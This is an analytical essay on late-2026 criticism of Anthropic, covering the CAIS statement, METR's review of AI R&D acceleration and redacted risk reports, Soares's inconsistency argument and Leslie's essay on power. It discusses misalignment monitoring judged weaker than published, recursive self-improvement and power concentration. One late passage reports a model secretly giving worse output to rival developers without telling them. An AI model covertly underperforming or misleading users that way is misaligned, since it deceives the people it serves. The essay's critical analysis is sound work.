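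Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the list as a whole. He accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost and sees no nefarious scheme behind them. But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public could not easily see. Amodei had acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. If Mowshowitz is right about a decision, it may still have made the world safer, but it is poor evidence of what Anthropic would do when nothing was forcing it.

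Some of the charges on Calvin's list fail the same test. Any company at the frontier buys chips and uses its own models for research, whether it is sincere about the race to the top or merely wants to win, so charges 1 to 4 don't show which kind of company Anthropic is. The RSP is stronger evidence, because a promise to pause requires almost nothing of a company until it applies, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached. But a sincere company might have done the same if it had come to believe that pausing alone would do harm, so the charge is serious but unproven.

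The draft bill may be the most revealing item on either list, because Anthropic did not mean the public to see it and so cannot have written it for show. It contained some provisions that a purely selfish company would have left out, such as those on automated AI research, but its standard for blocking models suited AI developers very well.

Most of Amodei's nine decisions restrict who may use Anthropic's models, delay their sale or support rules for the industry, while half of Calvin's list is about how fast Anthropic builds, which Amodei himself had said in September must change. As Amodei describes them, none of his decisions slowed the building of the next model, and a company can use a model for research for months while keeping it from customers. Mowshowitz thinks a record like Anthropic's could be good enough if making AI safe mainly takes competence and care, but that things look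 grim for everyone if the problem is much harder. Hubinger had already said that the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence.

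## The MisAnthropic Statement of 18 November

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it had organised. A large group of Anthropic's critics, who for most of the year had argued with the company individually, signed the three-sentence text. CAIS's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), openly linked the statement to the share sale.

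The signatories say Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such systems and that a few could use them to gain great power. They accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, and say it has "quietly weakened" its pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". In a preamble, the organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but say only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

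The statement did no visible damage to the sale. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, although US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more, which brought the final total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of this before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. All seven make chips or rent out computing power, so Anthropic will probably spend some of that money with them.

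### Who signed

About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that CAIS had counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. Anyone can sign through a web form, so the total matters less than the prominent names the organisers list. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) observed that those people rarely agree on anything about AI.

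Many of the signatories are AI safety researchers and campaigners. They include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, leaders of the PauseAI campaign, and Samin, who had made several of the same charges a year earlier. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed the statement, and he published his own essay on Anthropic the next day.

Guillaume Verdon, under the name Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, a movement to build AI as fast as possible, which is roughly the opposite of what PauseAI wants. Advocates of open-source AI, who want anyone to be able to download and modify powerful models, also signed. The best known is Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Another signatory, the philosopher Émile Torres, campaigns against the ideas that Torres thinks lie behind both the safety movement and accelerationism.

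Other signatories are famous for work outside AI. The legal scholars include Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard. Three of the mathematicians, Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford, hold the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig signed, as did the head of the Authors Guild. Because a Fields Medal doesn't give its holder special insight into a company's safety policy, and some of the technologists run AI businesses of their own, the statement has to be judged on whether its claims are true.

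The wording let people who disagree about whether self-improving AI is dangerous join the same coalition, because signers only have to believe that Anthropic says it is. Those who think the warning is true can call the race reckless, while those who think it is false can call the warning a sales pitch, or a pretext for rules that shut out competitors. Both positions make Anthropic look bad, but they leave out the founders' own view, that the danger is real and that a careful developer should still be among the leaders. Someone who believes that could accept most of the facts in the statement and still reject its conclusion.

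The signatories differ most in what they mean by "self-serving regulation." Calvin and other safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill served the company because it was too weak. An accelerationist is more likely to object that Anthropic wants any regulation. The signatories propose no law or other remedy, and it is hard to imagine one they could all have supported.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but see the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. He claimed that AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but were afraid to sign it.

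Money would be one reason to be afraid. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the seven co-founders' plan to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the offering price. With staff pledges, company matching and a new public benefit fund, the total for philanthropy could reach $156 billion. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) had reported in September that allies of the company already backed organisations that warn about AI. A group that hopes for such money has an obvious motive to keep quiet. But outsiders cannot check how many have kept quiet for this reason, because the people Hendrycks describes will not speak. A group might also decline because it disagrees, or because, like METR, it needs Anthropic's cooperation for its work.

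### Is Anthropic racing to build self-improving AI?

The claim that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI is easy to confirm, because Amodei has warned about it repeatedly and at length. By November, a good deal of evidence had also come out about whether the company was racing to build it.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it depends on what counts as leading. If the models applied the same standard in both months, the increase is more informative than the 26% figure.

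Anthropic has also published figures on how much more code it now produces, but its research has not necessarily sped up by as much. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose modelling some of his colleagues dispute, pointed out that other parts of research can become a bottleneck. If coding takes a fraction *f* of a researcher's time and AI makes it *s* times faster, while the rest of the work takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). If coding used to take half the time, making it instant would only double output. One reader of Kwa's post reported testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

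METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence, because it comes from outsiders who saw internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

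The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR estimated about twice the old pace for well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not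 apply to messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading of those figures, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was cutting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable worry, since publishing ways to make faster progress would make the race worse. But a company protecting a commercial advantage would say the same thing, and readers cannot tell from the redactions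 which motive was behind them.

METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong and that a bottleneck could still appear. The date is not very reliable because it is extrapolated from one uncertain doubling.

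METR also compared what Anthropic knew with what it told the public. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not false, but it left out the less reassuring part of the company's view, that the speed-up might exceed two.

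The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than, say, extra computing power. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much.

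In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with regulators before selling shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that it had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts expectations as well as observations, so this is enough to meet the threshold. Meeting it does not oblige Anthropic to stop, because the policy now requires a delay only in narrow circumstances.

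All this is strong evidence that Anthropic is using AI to speed up AI research, and that this is working. The evidence that it wants to be first is decent but less direct. CAIS says that Anthropic pitches self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. The company has also bought enormous amounts of computing power and told the White House that nobody can do safety from second place. On the other side, Amodei had asked the whole industry in September to slow down together. He might reply that Anthropic races because its rivals do, but he would then be admitting that it races.

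Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access, since much of the best evidence against the company would not exist otherwise. METR's staff started work a month before Amodei called on every frontier company to accept outside evaluators. A company mainly concerned with hiding how fast it was going would not have given them access.

### Branding, pledges, lobbying and power

Anthropic does use its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, but that is a fault only if the reputation is undeserved. The crudest version of the charge, that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products, is wrong. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, pointed out that the leaders now giving these warnings gave them before founding their companies, and often before joining the industry. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company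 ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 10% or higher.

But the signatories' charge could be true even if Anthropic's leaders are not lying. People can sincerely fear a technology, benefit from being known to fear it, and describe their own precautions too favourably. The two versions of the August risk report are a small documented example of the last. To prove that the branding is hollow, the signatories would have to show that Anthropic's precautions are no better than those of companies that boast less, but they do not attempt the comparison.

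CAIS is half right that Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges. Anthropic did weaken them, most of all in February, when it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. CAIS cites that change, but Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation, and journalists covered it as a retreat. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told one outlet that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. CAIS would have had a sounder case if it had cited some earlier changes that fit the word "quietly" much better. For example, Anthropic did not announce that it had dropped its commitment to plan for a pause.

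The leaked draft bill is the signatories' best evidence on lobbying. Its high bar for blocking a model and its override of state laws would have suited Anthropic. But the company has also supported rules its rivals disliked, including California's SB 53. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. A cynic could answer that such a rule would burden Anthropic less than the other two, because Anthropic already publishes regular risk reports and hosts evaluators. But any rule that requires what a careful company already does will burden that company less, so this alone cannot show that Anthropic lobbies for selfish reasons. The record supports the narrower claim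 that Anthropic backs regulation fairly often but prefers kinds that leave it a lot of discretion.

The accusation that Anthropic is trying to amass power has the least evidence behind it, at least as a claim about motive, though it is easier to defend as a claim about effects. The company took in nearly $118 billion from the two share sales, and if self-improvement works as Amodei fears, whoever achieves it first could become extremely powerful whatever their intentions. Amodei listed AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power. The founders' promise to give away most of their wealth counts against greed as their only motive, though giving away $112 billion also brings influence. Ian Leslie wrote about good intentions and power three days later.

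### What would a safe AI company be?

Amodei rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq the morning after the statement appeared. Inquisitr reported that he said beforehand there was a "gigantic difference" between how AI would go if people paid little attention to safety and if they were "obsessed" with it. He had already answered most of the specific charges in his October reply to Calvin.

The statement's main conclusion is unclear because the signatories never define "safe". If they mean that Anthropic's current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, METR has reviewed a similar claim. In October it assessed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the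 models were not capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as Anthropic improves them. Two weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving them at twice the old pace.

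"Safe" could instead mean safer than the competition. The signatories offer no evidence that Anthropic isn't, and many of its critics think it is. Mowshowitz had written in October that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. "Safe" could also mean ready to build superintelligence. Anthropic fails that test by Hubinger's account, because it does not yet have a plan for aligning one, though nobody has shown that any other company does either. Khlaaf uses the word differently. She thinks Anthropic has focused too much on distant catastrophes since its first safety policy and has neglected ordinary harms such as chatbot errors. A signatory could have any of these meanings in mind, which helped the statement attract signatures but makes it hard to test.

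If no company is safe in the most demanding sense, why did the signatories name only one? Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US and signed the statement, says people often ask her why she attacks Anthropic when there are worse AI companies. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she answers that Anthropic does the same harm as the others by trying to build superintelligence, and a further harm by popularising the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it. The organisers' preamble makes a milder version of the same point.

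This is a fair reason to hold Anthropic to its own words, but it concerns honesty more than danger. A reader who sees only the three sentences could easily conclude that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or xAI, which the signatories have not argued. If that reader is an engineer choosing an employer or a customer choosing a model, the statement will probably benefit a rival that may be less careful. Public criticism gives a company more reason to keep its word, which is good, but if only the company that made the promises is criticised, its competitors learn not to make any. CAIS could have avoided much of this by setting the other companies' records next to Anthropic's.

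## Nate Soares's charge of inconsistency, 19 November

The MisAnthropic Statement did not address the founders' main argument, which is that if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, a careful company should be among the leaders. Nate Soares, one of its signatories, addressed that argument the next day. His Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, was working on the alignment problem well over a decade before Anthropic existed. He and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to prevent anyone from building one.

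Soares published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) on Substack and posted excerpts on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for years and where he writes as So8res. He measures Anthropic against what its own leaders say they believe. The argument does not depend on the thesis of his book, so someone who finds the book far too gloomy can still take the essay seriously.

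### The argument

It has four premises:

1. Leaders of AI companies acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity.
2. They justify building such machines anyway by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors.
3. Anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on a greater one, which is to do everything in their power to change the circumstances.
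4. Anthropic is not doing that.

If all four are true, Anthropic is not acting as its leaders' stated beliefs require. Soares uses "the circumstances" to mean the dire situation in which building a technology that threatens everyone's life can look like the responsible choice.

Soares says he isn't confident whether it is moral to build superintelligence if you think you can do it more safely than others, or whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. His charge therefore wouldn't apply to a company that built superintelligence while doing all it could to end the race. It also wouldn't apply to a company whose leaders sincerely thought AI harmless, however careless they were. So his charge of inconsistency doesn't imply that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals.

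### The September interview with Anderson Cooper

Soares calls Anthropic's public communication "slimy" and cites video clips of its leaders as evidence. One example is an interview Amodei gave to Anderson Cooper of CNN in September 2026, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Cooper asked, "Do you earnestly believe that AI could kill all humans?" Coxon had written that the people building AI earnestly believed this. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon had not primarily been expressing concerns about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that characterization almost immediately. Soares says the closest Amodei came to answering was claiming that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high".

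Amodei's description of Coxon's concerns has some merit, because Coxon's main argument was about competitive pressure, which affects every company at the frontier. But Coxon had condemned both of his employers, in words that *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) also quotes, and he did so in a post announcing that he was leaving one of them. Huamani's report for the Associated Press began by saying that Coxon was resigning over the conduct of Anthropic and its competitors. Coxon is also the best authority on what he meant, so Soares's criticism is well supported here.

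Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* (2026) reported that in the same interview Amodei also said he "agrees more than he disagrees" with Coxon. This significant concession makes his other remark stranger. Coxon had accused Anthropic by name of gambling with people's lives, but Amodei suggested that the accusation was mainly about somebody else.

It is harder to judge from a few words whether Amodei also dodged the question about extinction. An executive who answers "yes" on television knows that the word will be the headline. But Amodei had been discussing the subject in public for years, and a former employee's warning had reached a huge audience four days earlier, so the question can hardly have surprised him.

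Cooper had interviewed Amodei before, for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, recounts that Amodei then called for heavier regulation of AI and did not think he and a handful of other executives should be in charge of its future. This sounds much like Soares's demand, since Amodei was saying that the circumstances were wrong and that someone should change them.

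Amodei was also very blunt with CBS on the same September weekend as the CNN interview. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks and "We need to slow down." In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he called the speed of progress a "warning sign". A company trying to keep the public calm would not have had its chief executive accuse the industry of lying. These interviews support a narrower criticism than "slimy". Amodei was frank about the industry, but much less so when Cooper asked him about human extinction and Coxon's criticism of his own company.

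### How likely does Amodei think catastrophe is?

Amodei gave his best-known estimate in September 2025, when Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei asked for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he hated the term, but he gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a "75% chance that things go really, really well". He had given the 25% figure before. The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves out middling outcomes, so he was probably conveying a rough level of worry rather than reporting a calculation.

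Other executives have made similar statements. Axios noted that Elon Musk had put his own figure as high as 20%, and that Google's Sundar Pichai had said he was optimistic but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". These statements support Soares's first premise as a description of the industry.

Amodei gave no new percentage in his January 2026 essay, but he judged the world "considerably closer to real danger" than three years earlier, a line quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as writing on 12 September that slowing down could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if researchers used the time well. He then told Cooper that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high.

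That answer is hard to reconcile with the 25%. Everything that goes "really, really badly" also goes wrong, so if Amodei still believed his 2025 figure, he thought the chance of things going wrong was at least one in four. Few people would call that "not all that high" when the stakes are this large. He may have lowered his estimate, but most of what he said in 2026 suggested the opposite, including his September warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within a year.

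None of these statements answers Cooper's question, which was about everybody dying. Amodei's fears include biological attacks by terrorists, dictators armed with AI and the collapse of the job market, and any of these could make the world go really badly while leaving most people alive. Someone could consistently put the chance of a terrible outcome at 25% and the chance of extinction at 2%. Critics who quote the 25% as Amodei's estimate of extinction are reading too much into it. Hubinger did answer the extinction question that same week, putting the chance within a decade at more than 10%.

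Soares's premise still holds, though the number is less certain. He needs only a chance large enough to demand extraordinary efforts, and even a few percent would be enough when the outcome is the death of everyone alive. His argument also doesn't depend on the leaders being right. Franzen worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders are mistaken about the danger, but they would still be failing to act on what they believe.

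### Is there a duty to change the circumstances?

The second premise accurately describes what Amodei has said for most of Anthropic's history. In June 2026, when ABC News asked him about a statement in which Anthropic had discussed pausing, he replied that countries and AI companies would all have to agree to a pause (Good Morning America 2026). Anthropic worried that a partial slowdown would let the least cautious developers catch up. The main philosophical question is therefore about the third premise, that building superintelligence under these conditions brings a greater duty with it.

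The law of necessity offers one way to defend it. Many legal systems excuse a person who breaks a rule to avoid a greater harm, but only if there was no less harmful way to avoid it. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin, but the excuse is much weaker if the hiker had a working phone and decided not to call for help. Anthropic makes the same kind of argument for building dangerous technology when it says that the race leaves it with no better option. The excuse lasts only as long as that remains true, so a company that relies on it has to keep looking for a better option. It also has to look harder than most, because it makes money while the race continues and may be too quick to conclude that nobody can stop the race.

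Soares's argument needs only a duty to take any step that lowers the total risk by Anthropic's own estimate. A duty to do "everything in your power" is stronger, and the obvious objection to it is that it is too demanding. Read literally, it could require Amodei to spend all of Anthropic's money on a campaign for a treaty, even if the campaign had almost no chance of success and left frontier AI development to less careful companies.

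Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *p* if the race continues with Anthropic in it, and a lower *r* if developers slow down together. An action such as lobbying for a strict law raises the chance of a joint slowdown by *d*, but it also weakens Anthropic, which adds *c* to the danger if the race continues. The action is worth taking if *d*(*p* − *r*) is greater than *c*. (This slightly overstates the harm, because *c* adds no danger if the slowdown happens.) With invented values of 25% for *p*, 15% for *r* and five percentage points for *d*, the greater chance of a slowdown reduces the risk by half a percentage point, so Anthropic should take the action unless weakening its own position would add more risk than that.

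Nobody can measure *d* or *c*, and Anthropic could always claim that the harm to its position was great. But Amodei has committed himself to a large *p* − *r* by saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, even a small improvement in the odds of an agreement is worth a considerable sacrifice. This conclusion follows from Amodei's own account of the danger and doesn't depend on Soares's.

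### Has Anthropic met it?

Soares says his essay also describes what it might look like if Anthropic lived up to its ideals. But his standard, to do everything possible to change the circumstances, is too general to apply to Anthropic without more specific criteria. Amodei's own proposals are a fair place to start, since he could not easily call them unreasonable. He has said that the public must understand the danger, that governments should make safety testing compulsory, and that frontier developers should slow down together.

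The best reply to Soares is that Amodei had publicly asked for all three by September. Amodei also wrote in his June policy essay that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Anthropic backed these laws, which are mainly about transparency, because Amodei thought stricter laws written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers.

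Anthropic has made some effort to change the circumstances. Its approach is sensible, though slow, and a company that only wanted to be left alone would not have taken it.

The draft bill that leaked in October is the best evidence on the other side. It would have overridden the three laws that Amodei had listed as achievements four months earlier. Replacing them with clearly stronger federal rules would make sense as the next stage of the plan he had described. But the draft made it very hard to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz said he would now find such a compromise unacceptable even on good terms, and he did not think these terms were good.

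The draft also left out pacing, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company was still working out "if or how" to turn the idea into policy language. Five weeks is a short time to draft a law on something nobody has regulated before, so the omission alone proves little. The word "if" is more worrying, because Amodei had said publicly that the industry must slow down and that governments would have to help, but his company was not yet sure it could ask Congress for such help.

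Amodei's earlier arguments are part of the circumstances too. In January Amodei, one of the best-known people in the industry, told a large audience that he could not see how anyone would persuade autocracies to stop, which gave officials who might have tried to negotiate another reason not to. Someone with a duty to make an agreement possible should at least be careful about declaring it impossible. By September he had changed his position and wanted governments to try, which by Soares's standard was probably the most useful thing he did all year.

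Taken literally, the fourth premise is true, because Anthropic has not done everything in its power, and probably no company has. By the weaker standard, the record is mixed, because Amodei's public arguments in the autumn were much closer to what Soares asks for than Anthropic's private lobbying was.

### Does bluntness cost influence?

Amodei has a principled reason for choosing his words carefully. In his January essay he argued that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent. He thought they had used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and the subject became politically polarised and gridlocked. If he is right, a chief executive who talks about extinction on CNN could make a slowdown less likely.

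Franzen's column is a small example of such a backlash. Less than two weeks after Coxon resigned, Franzen described the warnings as "doomsaying" and told readers not to worry. But he treats Amodei's pacing essay as part of the same wave of alarm as Coxon's post and Hubinger's estimate, so Amodei's more careful wording did not protect him from the backlash. That wording also makes the danger less clear. In January Amodei referred to the possibility that AI systems would pursue aims of their own as "autonomy risks", and few people hearing that phrase would guess that it includes the death of everyone.

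Amodei could have answered Cooper plainly without being sensational. He could have said that he thought it possible, that he could not put a precise number on it, and that slowing down would make it less likely. He had said something similar to Axios a year earlier, and his argument about backlash does not explain why he could not do so again.

A different defence is that Anthropic can change the circumstances only if it stays rich and near the frontier. Amodei said in October that the race to the top works far better from that position. Soares's LessWrong post initially drew only one comment, but two longer pieces published over the following ten days discuss this defence. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls commercial success "extremely useful for policy influence" and counts it in Anthropic's favour, though it judges the overall strategy deeply flawed. The point is reasonable,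 because members of Congress asked Anthropic for legislative language as one of the most important AI companies in the world, and they would not have asked a small research group that had stopped training models in 2023.

The other piece is by Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers, later led an internal infrastructure team and resigned in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) does not doubt that Amodei cares about the world or that the company selects for altruistic people. But Zarkesh thinks people who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so find it easier to compromise on safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case Anthropic required before it would risk falling behind.

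This is one person's impression, and Zarkesh arrived too late to have seen the company's early changes of strategy from the inside. But it shows the problem with the defence from influence, which applies equally well every year. Next year Anthropic will again have more influence if it is ahead, and so a reason not to risk its position. In the terms used above, the company can always find that *c* is too large. Influence that a company never risks cannot change anything, so anyone who relies on this defence should be able to say what Anthropic is saving its influence for and when it would use it.

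The defence also does not explain the Cooper interview. Only days earlier, Hubinger had been far blunter than Amodei, and investors still paid a record sum for the company's shares ten weeks later.

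## Ian Leslie on good intentions and power, 21 November

Soares accused Anthropic's leaders of failing to act on their beliefs. Other critics that week were more troubled by how completely people at the company share them. On 18 November, the day the MisAnthropic Statement appeared, the New York Times published an essay by Jasmine Sun about Anthropic's internal culture. Three days later Leslie (2026), a British author who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, drew on Sun's essay to ask, in *Reasonable and Unreasonable Men*, whether Dario Amodei's good intentions are any protection.

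According to Leslie, Sun talked to current and former employees, many of whom were about to become enormously rich. The prospect did not excite them, and they struggled to think of anything to spend the money on. They worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, and lived fairly frugally. They also felt weighed down by building something that they thought might well take over the world.

Sun found three assumptions behind the company's strategy. The first is that somebody will build a superintelligent AI whether or not Anthropic takes part. The second is that whichever company builds it will hold enormous power, including, in a former employee's words, "an army of tireless digital geniuses to do its bidding". The third is that Anthropic should be that company. Leslie mocks this last assumption ("We're the good guys"), so his version may sound cruder than Sun's. He also relays a report that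 Amodei thinks Anthropic may become more powerful than the US government and should start building relationships with nation states. That claim deserves some caution because Leslie's readers get it at second or third hand.

Amodei had already weakened the assumption that the race is inevitable by proposing in September that developers slow down together, which makes sense only if people have some control over the pace. The assumption about power is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. If rivals stay close behind Anthropic and copy its safety practices, several companies will share the power. If one company pulls so far ahead that it has more power than governments, the safety practices the others copied will hardly matter.

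### Honest reasoning and crazy conclusions

Leslie begins with Elon Musk, who had just claimed in an interview that America was behind the overthrow of Ukraine's pro-Russian government in 2014. Leslie calls this a Russian myth that Musk could have checked in moments. But he thinks Musk and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, succeed partly because they don't stop to weigh evidence. The essay's title refers to George Bernard Shaw's joke that reasonable people adapt to the world, so progress depends on the unreasonable ones.

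Amodei has the opposite temperament. He writes long, sober essays, calculates trade-offs, employs philosophers and has given Claude a "constitution" to guide its behaviour. Leslie accepts that he is honest and idealistic, but thinks this may be a reason to be more sceptical of him. Everyone expects Musk to believe preposterous things and discounts what he says, but few do the same with Amodei. Leslie writes that Amodei reaches his positions methodically, but "that doesn't mean they're not crazy."

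A careful argument can go wrong this way because its conclusion depends on every premise being true. Suppose each of Sun's three assumptions has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Someone who examines them one at a time and finds each convincing can easily feel much surer than that. The strategy could still be the best available at 51%, since a company may sensibly prepare for something that is only likely. But the company would also need a plan for the other half of the cases, including those in which governments could have stopped the race.

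Leslie thinks Amodei should have been suspicious when, after "long and earnest reflection", he concluded that he has a moral duty to build a company worth trillions of dollars and more powerful than governments. "I mean, that smells funny, doesn't it?" Leslie writes. Commercial and social goals usually conflict to some extent, which is why governments regulate businesses. Leslie objects that, over time, Amodei's good intentions "always converge with the maximisation of wealth and power", though he doesn't think Amodei is scheming.

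### The most beautiful coincidence in the world

Ben Thompson, who analyses the technology business in his newsletter Stratechery, had noticed the same convergence in June. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) starts from the commercial problem that AI developers had lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open competitors, mostly Chinese, soon imitated. If models become interchangeable, the profits will go elsewhere. Anthropic can avoid this by dealing directly with users and learning from their work. Thompson expects it to restrict other companies' access to its models in the name of safety while it does so.

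His main evidence was the release that month of Fable 5, a version of the Mythos model with guardrails. Anthropic began keeping all user data for 30 days, which it said was necessary to stop people getting round those guardrails. It also announced that Fable would perform worse for anyone using it to develop a rival frontier model, and that it would not tell them when this happened. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It later changed the policy, and Fable now passes such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

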